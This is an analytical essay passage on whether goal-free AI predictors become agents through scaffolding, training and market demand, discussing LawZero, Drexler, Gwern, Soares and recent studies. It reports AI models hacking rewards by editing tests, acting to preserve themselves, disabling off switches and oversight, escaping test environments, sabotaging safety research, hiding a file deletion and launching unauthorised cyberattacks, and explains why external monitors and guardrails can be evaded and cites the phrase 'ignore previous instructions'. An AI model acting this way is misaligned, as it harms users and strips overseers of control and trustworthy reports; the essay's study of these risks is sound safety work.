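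## Does a system without goals stay that way once people build on it?

Suppose LawZero succeeds in training a Predictor that favours no outcome. People will want to use its predictions in other software, and some of that software will take actions. Whether the result has goals depends on the whole system (the model, its scaffold, its tools and its instructions), so the system can persistently pursue a goal even if the model has none.

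### From rating chess moves to playing chess

Imagine a model that only rates chess moves. Given a position and a legal move, it estimates the probability that the player who makes the move will go on to win. It learned from a fixed archive of games, and its training rewarded only accurate estimates, so by LawZero's definition it has no preference between winning and losing. A programmer then writes a short loop around it:

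1. List the legal moves in the current position.
2. Ask the model to rate each one.
3. Play the move with the highest rating.
4. Wait for the opponent's reply, then start again.

If the model rates three moves at 48%, 55% and 61%, the loop plays the third. The system now behaves like a player that wants to win, although the programmer hasn't changed any of the model's weights. When the opponent blocks one attack, the system looks for another, much as James's frog searched for the rim of the jar.

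A critic of Scientist AI raised a similar example in an online discussion of LawZero's 2025 paper, arguing that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. According to the critic, a rater and a player differ only in whether people label their outputs as classifications or as moves. If people can describe almost any agent as a predictor with something attached, then calling a model a predictor is little help in judging whether it is safe to use.

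The critic is right about the whole system, and an opponent who loses to it has no reason to care which part contains the goal. But the goal's location matters to anyone who wants to change what the system does. If the programmer replaces "highest" with "lowest" in the third step, the system tries to lose. A model that favoured winning, and knew about the change, would have a reason to reverse its ratings so that the loop still played the best move, whereas a model that only aimed at accuracy would give the same ratings as before. The example shows that a few lines of code can supply a goal, and that people can find and edit those lines if the model has no goal of its own.

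### Goals that are hard to see in the code

Chess makes inspection unusually easy, because the rules define both the possible actions and what counts as winning. In other settings, someone can read the line of code that states the goal without foreseeing what the system will do to achieve it. Suppose a company builds a loop that always takes the action the Predictor rates most likely to get a project finished by Friday. The Predictor's best estimate of the chance of success is 90% if the system carries on normally and 97% if it first disables its off switch, because staff sometimes turn it off by mistake. The loop therefore disables the switch, even though neither part has a desire to survive and the code never mentions shutdown.

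Some loops have no explicit goal. A loop could use the Predictor to predict what a grandmaster would play and then play that move. The system would try to win because grandmasters do, although nothing in the code refers to winning. If the loop instead predicted and carried out what an ambitious executive would do next, the system would take on the executive's aims, including any the programmer hadn't thought of.

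Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a scaffold can easily make a text predictor goal-directed. For public access to Scientist AI, they suggest allowing only questions of fact and banning questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. The ban is meant to prevent misuse, and it would also block the grandmaster trick. It would not stop a developer with direct access to the model.

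Bengio and colleagues require every choice the scaffold makes to follow "explicit, audited criteria". They also specify that the Predictor keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers. Both are sensible precautions, but a different developer could write a scaffold with vaguer criteria and give the Predictor a memory.

### What LawZero's guarantee leaves out

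LawZero's safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built with the Predictor, and of systems in which several Predictors interact, to future work. LawZero said in its July announcement that its own current research includes extending the design to agents.

A guardrail is harder to use with an agent, because stopping partway through a task could be worse than continuing. For example, the guardrail might block an agent's next step when it is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new computer. Bengio and colleagues say an agent would need a cautious default action to fall back on. Someone would have to work out that action for each kind of task.

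An agent that searches for plans is also likely to find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose that the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. A single harmful plan then has a 0.1% chance of getting through. If the loop tries 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

This can happen without the loop favouring harm, as long as it finds some harmful plans that serve its goal well and keeps searching when the guardrail rejects one. LawZero's safety bound relies on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors or very large ones, but here the search picks out an existing error.

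Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand this kind of pressure might amount to solving the whole problem of making AI do what people intend. They say their own definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is more reassuring for a system that answers questions than for a system that keeps generating plans until the guardrail approves one.

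*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system. In its example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts what might happen. Independent verification and operational controls would then protect the wider system. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the mathematical work behind Scientist AI, argues that the remaining problem is partly one of governance, because no theorem about training can stop people from adding a scaffold.

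### Barak's forklift

If people build agents around a predictor, most of the resulting system's intelligence may still come from the part without goals. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, made this argument in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He compares a language model to a forklift, which supplies the strength while its driver decides what to lift. Barak argues that a language model can similarly supply intelligence to a person or an AI agent without having aims of its own.

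His main evidence is how developers used their computing power. In the comments on the post, he gives the example of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. He attributes 99.9% of its computing power to the predictor, which learned from static data, and the rest to adaptations such as reinforcement learning. He argues that nobody could train a model for 3.6 trillion steps by having it act and wait for rewards. If each reward took one second and the steps had to run one after another, training would take about 114,000 years.

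Barak's argument makes it plausible that developers can get most of a system's capability without rewarding it for pursuing goals. But training with such rewards may account for a larger share of capability now than it did in 2023. Developers can run many attempts at once, and a program can score a mathematical proof or code almost instantly, so waiting for rewards is less of an obstacle than Barak suggested.

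Even if the 99.9% figure still held, it would measure computing power, which is a poor guide to control. A forklift's driver weighs far less than the forklift but still decides where the load goes. One reader replied to Barak that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, citing AutoGPT, a program that called GPT-4 in a loop.

Barak agrees that people can and will build agents this way. He concludes that if many agents can use the same predictor, a world with many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent. He adds that such a world "might not be safer". Competing agents might keep one another in check, but an error in their shared predictor could affect all of them.

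### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could become capable of almost any task without one general agent in charge. In his model, *Comprehensive AI Services*, each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing a design. Together, the services cover a growing range of work, including the development of new services. General intelligence then belongs to the collection as a whole, which can supply agents but doesn't need one to run it.

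Suppose, for example, that a city wants a new bridge. One service discusses the city's needs in ordinary language, and another turns them into technical specifications. Other services generate designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications. People compare the best designs and decide what to build. None of the services has the task of improving itself or steering the world towards some overall goal. Drexler expects developers to select against any service that does unrelated work, because that work would waste resources.

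He applies the same reasoning to medicine. A single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. But real research consists of many smaller jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments and reviewing proposals. Different systems could do these jobs, and doctors, patients and regulators would keep their existing powers to object.

A system may still be an agent even if its work is divided among separate services. If a programmer connects a planning service to one that carries out plans, and feeds the results back into the planner, the combination can pursue a goal even though each service has a bounded task. Drexler himself says that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need more study. Some critics doubt that the hardest problems can be divided safely. They argue that either the services will be too limited to solve these problems, or one of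 them will be so capable that it raises all the original safety concerns by itself.

Drexler originally imagined many specialized systems, and he has since acknowledged that the breadth of a single language model weakens his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build than services. However, people can give the same broadly knowledgeable model many separate, narrow roles, such as translator or code reviewer, without letting it pursue a goal that spans all of them.

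Drexler's later work pays more attention to how people organize such systems. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) describes him as presenting AI as an ecology and asking what institutions people need to direct it. This follows naturally from the 2019 proposal, because nothing inside a translation or planning service can stop someone from joining them into an agent. The limits have to come from whoever assigns the tasks and connects the services.

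### Could the best plan be to build an agent?

In Drexler's scheme, people choose between plans that AI systems suggest. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that this choice could lead to agents. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than any human staff. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

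The argument works even if the tool wants nothing, so the title is misleading. A city might ask a planning program how to reduce ambulance response times. Two new ambulance stations would reduce the average to eight minutes, while giving the program direct control of dispatch and the traffic lights would reduce it to six. If the program is accurate and ranks plans only by response time, it has to rank the plan that gives it control first. Armstrong adds that a plan might create an agent less openly, for example by having people consult the tool so often that they end up always following its advice.

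One objection in the comments on Armstrong's post is that tools are passive. Google Maps doesn't send someone to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells, and a tool told to do one finite task and stop should do exactly that. Armstrong replies that a tool that suggests a plan and then stops could still suggest one that creates an agent. Another objection is that he relies on a toy example, whereas developers will probably build future tools by gradually improving earlier ones that never turned themselves into agents. He concedes that it is an open question how far the example applies to real systems.

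*Reframing Superintelligence* deals with a related worry, which is that a tool might manipulate people into accepting its plans. If developers train an adviser to produce results, they reward

probability that the client follows the advice × value of the result if they do.

Suppose plan A is worth 100 points and the client has a 50% chance of following it, while plan B is worth 60 but sounds more appealing, so the client has a 95% chance of following it. An adviser that multiplies each plan's value by the chance of its being followed scores A at 50 and B at 57, so it recommends the worse plan. Exaggerating B's benefits would also raise its score. Drexler's solution is to score each plan only by its value if the client follows it. A then scores 100 and B scores 60, and persuading the client doesn't change either score.

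This removes a reason to manipulate the client, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's point. If the client accepts the plan to give the program control of the traffic lights, response times will fall to six minutes, so that plan still ranks first. Drexler's other suggestion, that advisers present several options with their separate costs, benefits and risks, helps more because a loss of human control could be listed as a drawback alongside the shorter response time. People could still choose the plan that makes the program an agent, but they would know that it does so.

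### Can an outside filter keep an agent safe?

LawZero's main answer to the danger of agents is to have Scientist AI monitor them. A theoretical result limits what any such monitor can promise. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that sit outside a language model and try to block harmful prompts or harmful answers. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, they proved that

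- for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones;
- when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, there are cases in which no efficient filter can recognize the harmful answers, even if it uses more computing power than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone, and that an AI system's intelligence is inseparable from its judgement. Judgement here means the ability to recognise harm, so the result doesn't show that a capable system must have goals. The result also concerns worst cases, and a filter could still stop most of the harm that ordinary models would do. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they point out that attacks on computer systems have often begun as theoretical curiosities.

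The result means that Scientist AI, used as a guard that sees only an agent's inputs and outputs, can't be certain of catching every dangerous one, however honest it is. Making the guard more cautious helps only up to a point, since a guard that blocks everything is useless. LawZero expects Scientist AI to resist commands hidden in text, because it would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote and not as an order. That would protect the guard, but the agent it monitors might still obey the command.

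LawZero wrote in a 2025 paper that a guard must be as intelligent as the system it monitors. Ball and colleagues also ask why people who had a trustworthy AI that capable would use the untrusted one. One answer is that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Fornasiere and colleagues rely on this when they compare their design to mathematical proof systems, in which a limited but reliable checker can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source. This is a good reason to use a guard for tasks like proving theorems, but a weaker one for deciding whether a business plan will hurt someone, because judging the harm may be as hard as writing the plan.

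The impossibility result doesn't rule out guards that do more than filter text. A guard could examine the agent's internal activity, which the proofs assume a filter can't see. The people running the agent could also limit what it is able to do, so that a plan the guard missed would do less damage.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that safety sometimes requires agency, because carrying out an action may be the only way to find out how harmful it is. But the guard wouldn't have to act, because people could try the action on a small scale and record what happens. However, Scientist AI could learn from the trial only when LawZero trained a new Predictor. Until then, the guard would be relying on what people knew before the trial.

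## Does training for hard problems create goals?

Training may give a model goals even before a programmer adds the few lines of code that can turn a predictor into an agent. This could happen in three ways. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who write with goals in mind. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour achieves the rewarded result. And the behaviour that succeeds on long tasks usually includes pursuing an aim despite setbacks. Anyone who wants a capable AI without goals has to stop goals from forming in all three ways or show that these have less effect than people fear.

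### Imitating people who have goals

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio argues that the patterns a model learns from human text include the writers' goals. He thinks this may be one reason some models have acted to preserve themselves in tests where they encountered information that a new version would replace them.

The same behaviour could instead be a means to some other goal. A developer might remove a habit of imitating people who are afraid of dying by changing the training text, but a system that avoids shutdown in order to finish its work would keep avoiding it as long as it had work to finish.

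A model trained only to imitate text can produce many characters, which share no single goal. A pretrained model can continue both a tenant's letter asking for lower rent and the landlord's letter refusing it without having a view about the rent. Later training may make one character the model's usual one.

Models also don't seem to copy the way people choose goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a task in which the learner chooses its own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Some of these differences may come from later training, so they are only weak evidence about pretraining.

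### Rewarding whatever works

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares the attempts:

push on an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group.

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if the code passes a test and 0 if it fails. Two attempts fix the bug, one edits the test so that the broken code passes, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each attempt gets a push equal to its reward minus this average. A positive push makes the attempt's behaviour more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. All three passing attempts get a push of +0.625, so training reinforces the attempt that edited the test as much as each attempt that fixed the bug. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls this *reward hacking*,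 meaning satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The formula doesn't require the model to have a goal, and could instead strengthen a habit, such as editing any test that fails. But a habit only earns rewards on tasks it fits, while a model that works out what will count as success and aims for it can also earn them on unfamiliar tasks. This advantage should grow as the training tasks become more varied.

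Bengio writes that after training ends, a system trained this way continues to behave as if rewards were still coming. He uses "seek" to describe only this behavior and makes no claim about consciousness. He distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning, which should differ in how much goal-directedness they produce.

Training on checkable answers should do the least to create goals about the outside world. The model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if the final answer is right. Nothing it writes can change whether 17 times 23 is 391, so it would earn no reward for favouring some outside events over others. It may well learn flexible control, such as dropping a method that isn't working, but it can practise this entirely within its written reasoning. The exception is when the model can influence the checker, as with the test in the example.

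The training that Bengio calls agentic should produce the most goal-directedness. The model uses software or deals with people, and its reward depends on what it has changed, such as whether a ticket is booked. A model does better if it can tell which states of the world count as success and keeps acting until it reaches one, which is close to LawZero's definition of goal-directedness. Long tasks can also reward steps that are useful for many purposes, such as getting access to more files.

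Alignment training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Bengio calls pleasing the human raters a vague, informal goal. A preference about what raters think is a preference about the world, so this training seems more likely to produce goals than training on mathematics does. But raters often judge one reply at a time, which does little to reward planning far ahead, and they can also give low ratings to dishonesty and attempts to gain power.

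Developers usually combine all three, so it is hard to tell from a finished product's behaviour which one was responsible. Scientist AI would use none of them, because Bengio and colleagues require its training to be consequence-invariant. This raises the question of how much capability a developer loses by avoiding them.

### Do the best learners have to choose what to learn?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic case for agents and also argues that they will be more intelligent than tools. This is because an agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how much computation to spend on each problem, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it.

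Suppose an underground cable runs through 1,024 junction boxes and has one break, so the signal reaches every box before the break and none after it. A technician knows the last box has no signal. If she can choose where to test, she starts at box 512. A signal there means the break is further along, and no signal means it is before that box. Each test halves the number of places where the break could be, so she finds it in 10 tests (2¹⁰ is 1,024). If she tests the boxes in a random order, she can't be sure where the break is until she has tested the boxes just before and just after it, which takes about 680 tests on average.

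The advantage of choosing tests grows with the precision required. Locating a break ten times as precisely takes about ten times as many random tests, but only three or four more chosen tests. Gwern cites theoretical results, collected by Burr Settles, showing that on some simple problems, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

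Choosing what to try matters even more when success is rare. In Gwern's example, a robot arm is learning to grip an object. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that learned only from them would never learn how to grip it. An agent could instead repeat its most promising movement with small changes. Similarly, AlphaGo reached a professional standard by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself and reaching positions that those games didn't contain.

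The usual reply is that choosing good questions doesn't require preferences about the world. The technician prefers informative tests, but she would test the middle box whether she hoped the break was near the depot or far from it. Much of what Gwern's essay counts as action is even further from having goals. Examples are attention, which gives more weight to some parts of a network's input, and methods that let a network compute for longer on hard questions. Both can improve answers without affecting anything outside the computer.

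The reply fails if a test can change the answer. Suppose developers reward a system for quickly reporting where the signal stops, and it can operate the repair equipment. It could cut the cable just after the first box and then correctly report that the signal stops there. Developers can avoid this by letting the system choose only among existing records, or by having people decide which experiments to run, as in the plan for Scientist AI. Either restriction would slow the system down, and some experiments would never happen.

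Gwern's discussion of Go also suggests that learning from what people have already done can partly replace acting. A program learns much more from human games than from randomly generated boards, because the players had already looked for good moves. Human text can help a language model in the same way. But a model can't learn from text how an untested drug affects the liver, so somebody has to run the trial. Gwern is therefore probably right that a system that chooses its own data will learn faster, but that doesn't imply that the system must care what the data show.

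### Does finishing a long task require wanting something?

A long task requires more than choosing good questions, because the system also has to deal with whatever goes wrong. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argues that an AI able to do this will tend to want things. He says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. In an example he credits to Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

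In 2023, AI was bad at long tasks and showed little behaviour that looked like desire. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact, because a system that switched targets whenever it met an obstacle would rarely reach its original one. He calls the connection almost tautological, and it nearly is under his definition of wanting. The agents that now complete 27-hour tasks must want things in this sense, at least until the task is over.

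His other, more worrying claim is that a system may learn to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want good food, sex and friends who admire them. These wants used to lead to children fairly reliably, but with birth control people can satisfy them without passing on their genes. Soares expects an AI to end up with a similar mix of wants that happened to accompany success in training. If people later tried to shut it down, they would be an obstacle to satisfying those wants.

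One objection is that the wanting may be limited to the current task. A coding agent might try ten ways round a missing file, stop as soon as the user says the repair is no longer needed, and then spend an hour making the opposite change for somebody else. A scaffold can also divide a long task so that no single step involves much persistence. Soares mentions that AI found it hard to write a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing. A scaffold could have a model decide on the ending, write it down, and then draft one chapter at a time using those notes.

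In the comments on Soares's post, one defender replies that language models in a suitable scaffold do want things, and that wanting comes in degrees. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the claim less alarming. The shutdown argument requires a want that lasts beyond the task or is strong enough to override an instruction to stop. A later reviewer of the post also points out that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority whenever the two conflict.

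Wants that are local to a task can still cause trouble. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes models that disabled oversight after receiving an objective like "achieve your goal at all costs". In cases like these, people set the main goal, and the model added only the harmful step towards it.

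Some evidence also suggests that what a model learns on one task can spread to others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on real ones. When the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour rose sharply on all of Anthropic's other tests, and included sabotaging safety research. The model might have acquired a general goal of getting rewards. It might also have been imitating characters in human writing, where those who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways, so training that strengthened one trait could have strengthened the others. Under either explanation, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a goal learned on one task will affect only that task.

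Models that are more adaptable also seem to do better at complicated work. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between models' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, and their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. But better models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a correlation across models can't show that one ability depends on the other. Adaptability also isn't the same as wanting something, as the example of the technician with the cable shows.

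### Following one model through training

If reinforcement learning creates goals, signs of them should become more common as training goes on. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue *instrumental goals*, which are aims such as avoiding shutdown that help with almost any other aim. The benchmark has 76 scenarios covering six kinds of behaviour, including hacking, deception and running copies of oneself. In one scenario, an AI is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model has to say what the AI would do, including any steps that people might not immediately notice.

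Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these scenarios to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning. The table shows results for five of the versions.

| Version of the model | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
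| After training to prefer the better of two answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The evidence is stronger for the fall by the end than for the rise at the beginning. Between the first version in the table and the final one, the model stopped using instrumental reasoning in 13 scenarios and started using it in 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about one time in 47. For the rise after preference training, it started in 18 scenarios and stopped in 8, and a split that uneven would occur about one time in 13. The judging was also least reliable near the peak. At step 200, a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses, compared with 88% for the final version. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to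 22.4%, although Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions.

These results count against the idea that any reinforcement learning steadily increases power-seeking. They fit the expectation that training on checkable answers produces few goals about the world, since a correct proof earns the same reward whether or not the model has a goal such as acquiring more computers. But they don't cover agentic training, where the pressure to develop such goals should be greatest. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (fragments of words), so if later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some responses may have been cut off before they described a plan.

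Alparslan and colleagues warn that the benchmark measures what a model writes and can't establish that the model has a goal. Later training might have removed the instrumental reasoning, or only made the model less likely to express it.

### Behaviour that follows the grader

A test that changes a model's beliefs can get closer to its goals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They wanted to know whether a model does what it thinks its *grader*, the person or program that scores it, will reward. The method has three steps:

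1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented articles and papers implying that graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. Train the other copy on documents that imply the reverse.
3. Ask both copies to write code, and compare how often they use the first style.

The difference between the two rates is the *grader gap*. If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. Using two copies with opposite beliefs helps rule out the possibility that the documents simply made one style more familiar.

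Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership. The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. What the model believed graders rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

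As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This experiment resembles outcome devaluation, except that the researchers changed which action the model expected to earn a reward, not how much the reward was worth. A fixed habit of writing code in one style would have persisted after the change. The late versions instead changed their behaviour to match the new belief, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something more like a goal than a habit. It is unclear how far that goal extends. Højmark and colleagues don't try to determine whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, and they studied only one run of a frontier model.

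### What cheating rates measure

The models that companies release have usually had safety training as well, and they differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published test results for 20 of them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

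Developers want all these systems to complete difficult tasks, yet the rates of cheating vary widely, which suggests that a capable system need not cheat often. This gives some support to Drexler's view that developers can influence goal-directed behaviour through training. But the rates measure behaviour, and a model can behave well or badly for reasons that have little to do with whether it has goals.

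A model can cheat without pursuing a goal. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark any difficult test as "skip" without reasoning about rewards. Such a model would resemble Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. A model can also have a goal and rarely cheat, perhaps because it can complete the task honestly, because honesty is one of its goals, or because it expects someone to check.

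Averaging over scenarios hides some evidence that could help distinguish these cases. A model would score 8% if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 8% of its runs in every scenario. The first pattern would suggest that training had strengthened a specific trick, while the second would suggest a weaker but more general tendency.

Good conduct on one test may not carry over to another either. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its tests of AI capabilities, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks when people had asked them only to complete a security test.

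Researchers could learn more by combining the two kinds of test. They could take a model that rarely cheats and use invented documents to convince one copy that graders reward honesty and another that graders reward finishing the task by any means, then run both through Gray Swan's scenarios. If only the second copy started to cheat, the model's original low rate of cheating would have depended on what it expected graders to reward. If neither did, the model's honesty would be more robust, though it might still have other goals that the scenarios didn't bring out.

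## Do competition and demand favour AI agents?

Even if developers learned to train a highly capable model without goals, they would still need customers for it, and most customers want the job done for them. Gwern argues that people who use Google Maps, for example, would rather be driven to their destination than get good advice about which route to drive. The same essay also argues that agents learn faster than tools.

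### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument relies on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, and a machine does everything else s times as fast as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

Suppose a firm needs ten hours to produce a report, nine for staff to write it and one for a manager to check it. An AI that writes 10 times as fast as the staff cuts the total to 1.9 hours, and one that writes 100 times as fast cuts it to 1.09 hours. No AI can get it below one hour while the manager still checks the report. Skipping the check would save 10% of the time when staff write the report, but about 92% when the faster AI does. The temptation to drop the check grows as the AI improves, even if the check is as useful as ever.

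In high-frequency trading, where delays are very expensive, few firms can afford to have people approve decisions. Gwern thinks this makes it unsurprising that Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

People can also become the weakest part of a process. In advanced chess, where players may consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

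Gwern expects people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are "considerably worse". Regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop adoption, but Gwern thinks the pressure to adopt agents would remain.

### Can agents do paid work?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents are still considerably worse than people at paid work. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, the index consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

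The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement up to July came from the scaffold, in which a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted it or the budget ran out. The July leader, Claude Fable 5, could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend up to $50.

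The projects were worth about $600 each on average. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $930. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same spending limit, the cost would be about $360. This rough estimate ignores the possibility that agents succeed mainly on cheap projects, and it leaves out the cost of checking the work. Still, in four months agents seem to have gone from costing more than the work was worth to plausibly costing less.

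Checking is a large omission, because a client who accepted everything would get unacceptable work more than half the time. AI can't yet do the checking reliably. When the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tried using AI judges, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. Epoch's staff would also have had to correct the work agents did for them.

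The index also doesn't compare an agent with a freelancer who uses AI as a tool, which is the choice many clients face. It is good evidence that agents are quickly improving at whole jobs from a low level, but not that they are already the better purchase.

### How people use agents

Anthropic's staff rely heavily on agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents' work.

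We would expect this from Amdahl's law. The staff still supervised, but they could no longer read and approve everything. However, Anthropic sells these agents and has organized its work around them, so its experience is weak evidence of how far ordinary firms have moved from assistants to agents.

According to economic research by Anthropic, in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and leave Claude most of the decisions about how to do it. Over the study's seven months, customers increasingly gave Claude whole jobs. They appear to want a system that acts for them on goals they have chosen. That demand favours agents over tools, but it doesn't favour agents with lasting goals of their own.

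### What a whole economy might gain

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI can replace them, and people can make as many copies of it as their computing power allows. Sytsma modelled economic growth from 2025 to 2045 many times, using different assumptions.

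On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and by 2045 its economy was three to four times as large. But a few runs with explosive growth raised the average. The median advantage was 2.6 points, which over 20 years would make an economy about two thirds larger. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

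The model can't show whether agents are worth having, because much of the result follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. The number of people limits growth only in Tool World. The model also assumes that developers have made the agents safe. Sytsma acknowledges both points and calculates that the unmodelled benefits of tools, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth. This is an enormous sum, but a society that saw a serious risk of catastrophe could reasonably give up that much.

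### Two firms with the same choice

A firm deciding whether to build a tool or an agent compares its own profits, not the effects on the whole economy, and those profits depend on what its rivals do. The table shows a hypothetical case with two firms that can each build either one. It lists what one firm earns, in tens of millions of dollars a year, and the same table applies to the other firm.

| | Rival builds a tool | Rival builds an agent |
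|---|---|---|
| Firm builds a tool | 3 | 0 |
| Firm builds an agent | 4 | 1 |

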